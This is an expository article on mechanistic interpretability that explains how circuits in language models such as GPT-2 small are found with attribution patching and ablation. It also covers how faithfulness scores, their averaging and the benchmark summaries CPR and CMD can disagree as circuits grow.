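# Faithfulness of circuit explanations in language models as the circuit grows

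## What a circuit is and how one is found

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of this research on language models studies circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. They test the claim by switching off everything outside the circuit, and they call the circuit faithful if the model still does the task as before.

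In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described an early and much-studied circuit that they found by hand. It explains how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Automatic methods now do most of the searching, and they can return a series of circuits, from a few dozen connections up to the complete model. Each larger circuit in the series does not necessarily match the model better than the one before, largely because of how the series is built.

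### The model as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token, the embedding. In each layer, attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) read from the stream and add their output to it. An attention head carries information from earlier positions to the current one, while an MLP works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. After the last layer, the model computes a score, the logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would come next, and converts the logits into probabilities.

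To turn this into a graph, researchers treat the embedding, each head, each MLP and the logits as nodes. An edge is the path by which one node's output enters another. Because components only add to the stream, each node's input is the sum of the outputs of all the nodes before it. A head in layer 9 therefore has edges from heads in layer 2 as well as from heads in layer 8. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the software never computes these long-range edges one by one. It keeps a running total, which the graph splits back into its terms.

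Each attention head has three inputs. The query (from the current position) and the keys (from the positions the head can attend to) together determine how much attention each position gets, while the values determine what the head copies from there. Most recent work therefore draws three edges from every earlier node into a head, one for each input. The separate edges help show how one head affects another. In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, for example, a group of "S-inhibition heads" writes into the queries of the "name mover heads" that produce the answer. This changes which name those heads attend to, but not how they copy it.

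In GPT-2 small, a head in layer *l* (starting from 0) has 1 + 13*l* nodes before it and three times as many incoming edges. The 144 heads together receive 31,320 edges, the MLPs 1,014 and the logits 157, for a total of 32,491. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give the same total in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Circuit size is the number, or the share, of these edges that a circuit keeps, so a circuit of 1,000 edges is about 3% of the model.

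A node can also be a single neuron, or one head at one token position. Wang and colleagues counted the second way, and their 26 heads amount to 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The automatic methods below mostly ignore position and keep or drop an edge at all positions together.

### Tasks and counterfactual prompts

In circuit work, a task has to be measurable. It consists of a set of prompts, a counterfactual prompt for each, and a metric. A counterfactual prompt keeps the form of the original but changes a detail so that the original answer is no longer correct.

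The sentence about Mary and John is an example of a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The right continuation is "Mary", the name that the sentence does not repeat. The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. However, the metric compares only those two names and leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens.

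For the counterfactual, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally". Neither "Mary" nor "John" is now the better answer, and the mean logit difference falls from 3.80 on the original prompts to 0.03. Comparing the two prompts doesn't identify components that respond only to what they have in common. Both call for a name at the end, so a component that only signals that a name comes next behaves the same on both and will look irrelevant.

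The choice of counterfactual therefore largely determines which task the circuit explains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) list eight counterfactuals for a single IOI prompt in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Most of them swap the two names somewhere in the prompt or introduce new ones. They point out that using a random name in the counterfactual changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random one.

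The other standard task, Greater-Than, comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a two-digit number above 41. Many answers are correct, and summing logits over a set of answers isn't meaningful, so the metric is a probability difference, the total probability of 42 to 99 minus that of 00 to 41. It ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. The counterfactual prompt changes the start year to 1701. The model then spreads its probability over years from 02 upwards, many of which are too early for a war that began in 1741.

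Both tasks come from templates, which makes the pairs easy to write. *Beyond Patching* (2026) says such pairs are substantially harder to construct for naturalistic text or behaviour that takes several steps. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, say this difficulty has kept the field largely confined to a few canonical tasks.

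### Switching a component off

Researchers ablate a node in a transformer by replacing its activation (the vector it outputs) with one that no longer carries information about the input. They can't just remove the node, because later nodes still require a vector from it. The replacement can come from several sources.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later nodes may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, so zeroing it could do damage unrelated to the task.

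Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. In every IOI prompt one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the signal that a name is repeated, which is half of what the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

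Resample ablation uses the activation from one other prompt, normally the counterfactual. Conmy and colleagues prefer it, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push the model into internal states that no real input would produce. But on two tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms, their search did poorly with resample ablation and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also use resample ablation, but consider mean ablation a reasonable substitute and expect similar results from it.

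Ablating an edge is more delicate than ablating a node, because a node's output may need to reach one later node intact and another one in ablated form. The additive stream allows for this. Write *z<sub>u</sub>* for the output of node *u* and *z′<sub>u</sub>* for its output on the counterfactual prompt. To run a circuit, one gives each node *v* the input

$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big],$$

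where *i<sub>uv</sub>* is 1 if the circuit contains the edge from *u* to *v* and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit, this is the full model on the original prompt; with none, it is the full model on the counterfactual. A circuit with 1% or 2% of the edges sits very near the second case, and almost everything its nodes read comes from the wrong prompt. Note also that *z<sub>u</sub>* is the output of *u* in the current run. If *u* itself has received partly ablated input, its output will already differ from the full model's, and the difference travels on to every node that the circuit connects to it.

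### Scoring the edges

Exact patching is the direct way to find which edges matter. It ablates one edge at a time, runs the model, and records the change in the metric. Testing every edge in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all these runs with one estimate from calculus. Ablating the edge from *u* to *v* changes the input of *v* by exactly *z′<sub>u</sub>* − *z<sub>u</sub>*, because that input is a sum and the ablation swaps a single term. If the change is small, its effect on the metric *M* is roughly the change multiplied by the slope of *M* at that point. In the form that Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, use, the attribution score of the edge is

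$$g(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M,$$

where ∇<sub>v</sub>*M* is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of *v*, taken on the original prompt.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, the activation changes by (−2, 1), and the gradient of the logit difference is (1, 0.5). The score is −2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5. Ablating the edge should therefore lower the logit difference by 1.5, which means the edge supports the right answer. A positive score would mean the edge opposes it. Some researchers, including Mueller and colleagues, subtract in the other order, so their helpful edges have positive scores. Scoring all 32,491 edges takes only a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass.

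However, the score is only a linear approximation of a nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error of this approximation for whole components, where the formula has the same form. If δ is the change in activation and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the leading term of the error is ½ δᵀ*H*δ. If δᵀ*H*δ were 2 in the example above, the corrected estimate would be −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, a third of the original. Zhang and Wang found that such cases can't be predicted from the component itself, because the curvature that matters comes from the rest of the network downstream. This downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). They propose computing the second-order term directly, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass, and only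 for components whose first scores look unreliable.

An earlier repair is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov. It deals with slopes that happen to be flat at the one point where EAP measures them. Imagine a model with a single activation *a*, whose metric rises with *a* until *a* = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Ablating it takes the metric from 1 to 0, but at *a* = 3 the slope is zero, and so is the EAP score. EAP-IG averages the slope over several points on the line between the two prompts. With five points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) only the first has a slope of 1, the average is 0.2, and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This still falls short of the true −1, but the activation no longer looks irrelevant. In a real model the points lie between the embeddings of the two prompts,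 and the network computes all later activations from there:

$$g_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right),$$

with *x* and *x′* for the embeddings of the original and the counterfactual prompt. Setting *m* to 1 gives plain EAP again. The authors use *m* = 5.

Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from EAP. The reason is less clear. EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer to the results of exact patching, and its ranking of all edges agreed with the exact ranking significantly less than EAP's did. Its ranking agreed better than EAP's on roughly the top fifty edges, which are the ones that matter for a small circuit. Averaging only the slopes at the two ends of the line worked about as well on every task but one, so the details of the integration probably matter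 less than including the counterfactual end at all. On IOI, neither EAP nor EAP-IG matched exact patching.

Mueller and colleagues later compared a wider range of methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and EAP-IG performed best on average. Seth and colleagues recommend it as the default in their toolkit. Where exact patching was feasible, it did not always perform best. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, but they also give a more fundamental reason that applies to every method in this family. Each score measures the effect of ablating one edge while all the others stay intact. Testing a circuit means ablating tens of thousands of edges at once, and their combined effect need not equal the sum of their individual effects.

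### From ranked edges to circuits of growing size

Given the scores, the obvious way to build a circuit of *n* edges is to take the *n* highest, ranked either by how much each edge helps or by absolute score. Ranking by how much an edge helps gives circuits that do well on the task. Ranking by absolute score also includes edges that push against the right answer, which are part of how the model works. For example, the IOI circuit contains "negative name mover heads" that lower the logit of the name they attend to. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov therefore rank by absolute score, though they accept that the other ranking would give better-performing circuits.

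A plain top-*n* list can also fall apart. Take a toy model with an embedding, a head A, a later head B, an MLP and the logits, and these absolute scores:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| MLP → logits | 1.5 |
| A → B | 1.2 |
| B → MLP | 0.9 |
| embedding → A | 0.6 |
| embedding → B | 0.5 |
| A → logits | 0.2 |
| embedding → MLP | 0.1 |

The two highest-scoring edges, MLP → logits and A → B, share no node. The greedy construction of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov avoids such disconnected edges by growing the circuit backwards from the logits. Each step adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit, along with the node at its other end. Here it adds MLP → logits, then B → MLP, then A → B (which only becomes available once B is in the circuit), then embedding → A. A clean-up step then removes every node that no path connects to the embedding,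 since such a node would receive only ablated input.

In the toy model, the clean-up removes every edge from the circuits with one, two or three edges. The fourth edge completes the path, so the clean-up keeps all four. Something similar happens in practice. On subject–verb agreement (continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is"), the clean-up removed every edge from the EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, and much of the rest depends on that edge.

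Repeating the construction for increasing values of *n* produces the series of circuits. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov go from 30 edges to 1,000, and to 2,000 where necessary. Mueller and colleagues use ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For a fixed set of scores, each circuit contains all the smaller ones, so any change in behaviour from one size to the next comes from the added edges.

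Some methods don't use a fixed ranking. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm starts from the full graph and works back from the output, deleting each edge whose ablation shifts the model's output distribution by less than a chosen threshold. Mask-learning methods give every edge a number between 0 and 1, train these numbers to preserve the model's output with as few edges as possible, and then round them to "in" or "out". Training a mask on a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, first narrow the graph with attribution patching and then train a mask on what is left. They report that this kept the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, which attribution patching alone discards when the circuit has to be very small.

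## What a faithfulness score measures

Each circuit in such a series gets a faithfulness score, which compares the circuit's behaviour on the task with the full model's. Researchers calculate this score in several ways, and the same circuit can score well by one method and badly by another.

### The formulas

Let *m*(N) be the metric for the full model, usually its mean logit difference. Let *m*(C) be the metric with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and *m*(∅) the metric for an empty circuit, with every edge ablated.

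Wang and colleagues used the absolute gap between *m*(N) and *m*(C). For their IOI circuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so they credited the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. Because the gap is absolute, a circuit with a logit difference of 4.02 would have received the same score as theirs, which had a logit difference of 3.10.

Soft faithfulness is the ratio of the two values. The normalised version first subtracts the empty circuit's value from both:

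$$\text{soft} = \frac{m(C)}{m(N)}, \qquad \text{normalised} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Mueller and colleagues use the normalised version because both 0 and 1 have a clear meaning. A circuit that scores 0 has the same logit difference as the fully ablated model, and one that scores 1 has the same logit difference as the full model.

The difference between the two formulas' scores depends on the counterfactual. With the IOI counterfactuals of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, the empty circuit's logit difference is almost zero, so a circuit with half the full model's logit difference scores about 0.5 on both formulas. If the counterfactual instead makes the rival answer correct, the empty circuit might have a logit difference of −4 and the full model 4. A circuit that gives the two answers equal logits would then have a soft faithfulness of 0 but a normalised faithfulness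 of 0.5.

A negative soft faithfulness means that the circuit ranks the wrong answer above the right one. A negative normalised score means that the circuit is further from the full model than the empty circuit is. A score above 1 on either measure means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A circuit that scores 1.5 is as far from the model's behaviour as one that scores 0.5, although the higher score can look like success.

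Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same top token, regardless of the margin. Haklay and colleagues note that soft faithfulness is more common but consider the hard version closer to actual behaviour. Either score can be high while the other is low. If the logit difference in favour of "Mary" is 4 in the full model and 0.2 in the circuit, the top token may well be the same, although soft faithfulness is only 5%. The logit difference between the two names can also match exactly while the circuit's top token is some third word. Unlike accuracy, hard faithfulness also counts agreement on wrong answers.

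### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. Each is perfectly faithful without the other, but an explanation of the model should include both.

They therefore add a test of completeness, which removes any set of components K in the circuit from both the circuit and the full model, then compares the two again. In the example, if K is the first of the twin circuits, removing it leaves the proposed circuit empty, while the full model still does the task with the second. A real circuit has too many possible sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, gave only small discrepancies. A greedy search for the worst case found sets with a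 discrepancy of up to 3.09, which is most of the full model's logit difference. By this test, their strictest, the circuit was far from complete, even though it was 87% faithful.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a simpler version. It removes the entire circuit and checks that the model does no better than with everything ablated. On its scale, a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Either twin in the example would have a completeness of 1, the worst value.

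Minimality concerns the opposite mistake, including too much. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as minimal if every component makes a substantial difference in at least one situation, possibly only after some others are removed. Without this requirement, the full model would be the best circuit, since it is trivially faithful and complete.

### Averaging over prompts

All of these scores summarise many prompts, and it matters whether the averaging comes before or after the ratio is taken. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both pairs average 2.5, so the ratio of the means is 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. The ratios for the individual prompts are 50% and 300%, which average 175%. The circuit's hard faithfulness could still be perfect, because the right answer has a higher logit than its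 rival on both prompts, in both the model and the circuit.

The ratio of means is a weighted average of the single-prompt ratios, with each prompt weighted by the full model's logit difference. Here that gives (4 × 50% + 1 × 300%) / 5 = 100%. Prompts on which the model barely prefers the right answer therefore get little weight. The mean of ratios weights every prompt equally, so one tiny denominator can dominate the result. For example, a prompt where the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1 would score 10,000%.

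The 87% faithfulness score for the IOI circuit is a ratio of means. A reviewer of the original paper asked about the mean of ratios, and its authors replied that the two must be equal because averaging is linear. Linearity does make the mean of differences equal to the difference of means, but the mean of ratios need not equal the ratio of means.

Some later work uses the mean of ratios. In *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models check arithmetic, the circuit search starts from the 100 highest-scoring edges and adds 20 at a time until the mean of the per-prompt ratios is between 99% and 101%. A circuit that scores 0% on half the prompts and 200% on the other half would still fall within this narrow window, because its mean is 100%.

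### Six choices behind every ablation

A faithfulness score depends on other decisions besides averaging. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes an ablation experiment in terms of six choices and varies them on circuits published by other researchers.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, or neurons | Heads |
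| Component | Nodes, edges or branches | Nodes |
| Value | Zero, noise, mean or resample | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or those the circuit specifies | Specified |
| Direction | Destroy information in a run on the original prompt, or restore it in a run on the counterfactual | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

A branch is a complete path from input to output. Ablating branches is the most precise option because it separates a node's effect along one path from its effect along another. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is often impractical, and Miller and colleagues leave it out of their experiments.

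The direction of the intervention and the set it targets together determine what counts as a good result. On the original prompt, the model should still perform well when everything outside the circuit is ablated, but its performance should collapse when the circuit itself is ablated. On the counterfactual prompt, putting the original activations back into the circuit should restore the right answer. This last test resembles the first but is more lenient, because the restored information can then travel through edges outside the circuit.

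Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, including those behind the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, and found that no two of them made all six choices the same way. The studies also differed in their metrics.

### The IOI circuit tested again

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, which left every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those they had not claimed were part of it. Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead. With mean ablation at the specified token positions, which they consider the closest match to the original hypothesis, the score rose from 87% to around 150%. Ablating edges keeps strictly fewer connections than ablating heads, so the smaller circuit had the larger logit difference, which was also further from the full model's.

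Miller and colleagues then varied the other choices. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and the difference was clear for nodes but not statistically significant for edges. Scores were also consistently lower when they ignored the circuit's token positions and treated all positions alike. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit after such results, and might have included different edges.

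The score also depended on the prompts. In half of the IOI templates the names come in the order ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to Mary"), and in the other half in the order BABA ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to Mary"). The circuit scored systematically higher on BABA prompts, so the published figure averages two different results. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean for ablation. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. The score may rise because a mean over only a few prompts retains traces of particular names, which push the model towards specific wrong answers, and these traces average out in a larger sample.

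Chance alone can't explain shifts of this size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how much the score for the same circuit can differ between two samples of test prompts. With 200 prompts and circuits of 5% of the model, the 95th percentile of that difference was typically 5.6 percentage points. That estimate comes from other circuits, so it is only a rough guide here, but the shift from nodes to edges was about ten times as large.

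Two other circuits behaved similarly. One completes parameter names in Python docstrings, in a four-layer model with no MLPs. The researchers who found it ablated nodes with resampled activations and reported that the circuit's top token was correct on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model, though not necessarily on the same prompts. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. When they restricted the circuit to its stated token positions, its scores fell sharply, the opposite of what happened with IOI. They infer that the circuit's components contribute substantially at positions its description omits.

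The other circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B. With everything mean-ablated, the model picks the right sport about a third of the time, no better than guessing. With everything resample-ablated, it is never right, because the counterfactual always features an athlete from a different sport and so supplies a wrong answer. The circuit also drops to 0% under resample ablation, although it did well under mean ablation. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything needed for the answer.

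### The spread across prompts

Even with all six choices fixed, the IOI circuit's score varied from prompt to prompt. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and suspect that very high and very low scores partly cancel out in the average. They recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

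Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider most of this variation harmless. It remained when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, all with the same number of edges, so it does not arise just because a single circuit suits some prompts better than others. On one template for subject–verb agreement, most of the per-prompt circuits had a faithfulness close to 1, but one differed from 1 by about 20.

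The worst scores mostly came from prompts where the full model's output barely changed between the original and the counterfactual, so the score's denominator was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on other prompts. The same pattern held for three tasks on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

Division by a small number is only part of the explanation, since the numerator could have shrunk in proportion. Wu and colleagues find that when the model's reaction is weaker, the contributions of the most important edges shrink much more than those of the many minor ones. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captures a smaller share of the total. They conclude that comparing scores across prompts doesn't show which prompt has the better circuit, and that an overall score should penalize a circuit less on prompts where the model's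 own reaction is small. The ratio of means already does this to some extent through its weights.

This explains the absurd outliers well, but ordinary prompts are still a concern. A large absolute gap on a prompt with a strong reaction is a real mismatch, and the ratio of means can hide it when an opposite mismatch on other prompts cancels it out.

### A model with two true circuits

Nobody knows the correct circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to tell which of two conflicting scores to believe. Miller and colleagues therefore tested the two tiny transformers that Conmy and colleagues had used. These were compiled from known programs, so we know exactly what each part does.

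One of them outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers, but the program uses only the MLP in the first and the attention head in the second. The disputed edge runs directly from the input to that head, which uses the edge only to get the encoding of each token's position.

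This encoding is the same in every prompt because the third token is always in third place. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the output doesn't change and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation erases information that the head needs, so the edge has to be in the circuit. The two tests give different results for the same fully understood model, and both are correct.

This explains why the search by Conmy and colleagues did poorly with resample ablation, because they had defined the true circuit by zero ablation. Two of their three algorithms also scored nodes rather than edges. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the edges needed under resample ablation and adapted those two algorithms to score edges. All three algorithms then recovered the true circuit perfectly, both on this model and on a second compiled model that reverses a sequence.

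### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no single best circuit until one also specifies the ablation and the metric. In IOI, for example, zero ablation requires the circuit to produce the signal that a name should come next, whereas mean ablation leaves that signal in place. Mueller and colleagues also hold that the metric helps define the task.

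The compiled model is proof that this can happen, but it explains only some of the variation in the IOI scores. Using mean activations instead of resampled ones changes the information that a circuit receives from outside, and therefore its task. Testing edges instead of nodes keeps the task the same but tests a different circuit. Averaging the ratios in a different order changes only how they are summarized, not the circuit or the task.

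Zero ablation can do unrelated damage, and it can also make a set of components look better than it is. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to low-resource languages, faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one comparison set of attention heads had high faithfulness under zero ablation, but removing those heads did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that zero ablation may have silenced other heads that were interfering with the task, and it uses mean ablation for its main results.

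In the online discussion of the work by Miller and colleagues, one commenter argued that a clear enough question determines the right ablation. The commenter recommended zero ablation for finding out what it takes to produce a behaviour from scratch and resampling for studying typical behaviour over a range of inputs, and considered mean ablation only an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Miller and colleagues replied that they too were saying the question and the ablation belong together. They disagreed about mean ablation, arguing that resampling takes no more compute and that it biases the model towards one particular wrong answer, as the sports circuit shows.

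The commenter then explained that the ideal would be to resample many times and average the outputs. Mean ablation averages the activations first and runs the model once, which can give a different result in a nonlinear network. Suppose a later component outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise, and the ablated activation is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. The average activation is 0, so mean ablation gives an output of 0. Resampling gives outputs of 1 and 0 equally often, which average to 0.5.

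A second objection was that the term "mean ablation" is too vague unless the paper specifies which prompts were used to compute the mean. Replacing activations with their mean over general web text would remove the signal that a name comes next as thoroughly as replacing them with zeros. The authors accepted this and called their wording imprecise. The commenter also pointed out that ablating the circuit tests whether it is necessary, while ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. The authors agreed that they should have tied their six choices more closely to the literature on causality.

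The choice of ablation affects some methods much more than others, at least for ranking heads, which is an easier test than running a circuit by itself. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a method for finding heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the usual IOI heads are missing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its ranking of heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with zeros, means, resampled activations and random noise. A ranking based on ablating heads one by one ranged from 0.60 with zeros to 0.75 with means.

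### Conventions since 2025

Benchmarks have since standardised much of this. *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues) uses the normalised formula with the logit difference as its metric. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual, whose activations replace those outside the circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rules to eight new methods from three teams, using a private set of test prompts. Both evaluate a method by its circuits at many sizes rather than by a single score.

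These rules also favour some methods over others. Mueller and colleagues compared circuits found with three replacement values: the counterfactual activations, the mean, and a constant optimised to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. The circuits found with counterfactual activations scored best. Mueller and colleagues had expected this because the search then resembles the test, as in the compiled model.

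Most papers now normalise by the fully ablated model in some way, but they use different replacement values. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses mean ablation and a ratio of means. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mainly uses zeros and repeats its main experiments with means. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses means, because paired prompts can't reveal a component whose activation is the same in both. It acknowledges that mean ablation is an easier test than causal scrubbing, which also replaces activations inside the circuit wherever the proposed explanation predicts that the output won't change.

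Scores may not be comparable even when they use the same formula. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) normalises in the usual way with mean ablation, but its circuits consist only of MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards. All attention heads and earlier MLPs stay intact during the test, whereas a score of 0 is set by a model with every head and every MLP neuron ablated. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score well above 0.

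Small circuits seem to be the most sensitive to the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which further trains models so that a task depends on fewer edges, tested its circuits with counterfactual activations and then tried other replacement values. With mean activations, two of its docstring circuits fell to an accuracy of zero, while one in another model kept 92%. Among circuits from models without the extra training, those that withstood the change generally contained most of the model's edges. This fits with the large amount of ablated input that a small circuit receives. *Circuit Condensation* therefore uses the same ablation for every circuit whose size it compares. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports the dependence on ablation as a result in itself, showing how the measured effect of a fixed set of attention heads changes under three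 interventions.

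## Comparing circuits across sizes

Circuits built from the same ranking of edges can score anywhere from poor to nearly perfect on faithfulness, depending on their size. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) measured one such series for IOI, in a copy of GPT-2 small trained somewhat further on web text. The circuit with 128 edges had a normalised faithfulness of 0.13, the one with 512 edges 0.73, and the one with 1,000 edges 0.87. The scores then barely changed until 16,000 edges, about half the model, where they reached 0.98.

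A faithfulness curve plots faithfulness against circuit size for the whole series of circuits. With the normalised formula, the curve always ends at 1 because the last circuit is the full model. If it rises to about 1 early and stays there, a few edges are enough for the task. A flat stretch below 1 means that the edges added there hardly affect the metric and that something the model uses is ranked much lower. Researchers call a stretch above 1 overshoot. Where the curve falls, a larger circuit has a lower score than a smaller one. The curve need not start at 0. All of Elimadi's circuits with 64 edges or fewer had negative scores.

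The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how a curve looks. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges take up 1% of the width of a linear axis, but a third of the width of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.1% to 100%.

### Two areas and the questions they answer

To avoid having to choose one size, Mueller and colleagues summarise the whole curve by two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1:

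$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk,$$

where *C<sub>k</sub>* is the circuit with a share *k* of the model's edges and *f* is its normalised faithfulness. A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. Nobody can test every size, so MIB tests ten (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%) and joins the points with straight lines.

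Suppose method A's curve stays at 1.4 over the first half of the size axis, method B's stays at 0.8, and both stay at 1 over the second half. A's CPR is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2 and B's is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, so A is better on CPR. CMD measures only the distance from 1, which is zero for both methods over the second half. A's CMD is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and B's is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so B is better on CMD.

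The reason for the disagreement is easy to see if one splits the area between the curve and 1 into two parts. Let *O* be the part above 1 (overshoot) and *S* the part below 1 (shortfall). Then

$$\text{CPR} = 1 + O - S, \qquad \text{CMD} = O + S.$$

Without overshoot, CPR equals 1 − CMD, so both rank methods in the same order. With overshoot, the rankings can differ, because overshoot raises both scores but a higher score is better only for CPR. In CPR, overshoot at some sizes can also offset shortfall at others. Suppose a curve stays at 1.4 for half the axis and at 0.6 for nearly all of the rest. Its CPR is about 1, the same as a perfect method's, but its CMD is about 0.4 because its circuits are far from the model at nearly every size.

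CPR measures how well a method finds components that help the model do the task, while CMD measures how closely the circuits reproduce what the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims legitimate, but say that earlier studies often mixed them, for example by searching for components with any strong effect and then scoring the circuit by its performance.

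The choice of summary affects how people build circuits. In *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, their entry to the 2025 shared task on MIB, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used a different method for each summary. For CMD, they filled a fixed part of the circuit with the edges that help most and the rest with the edges that have the largest absolute scores, whether they help or not. For CPR, where harmful edges only lower the result, they recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training prompts and kept the edges that helped consistently.

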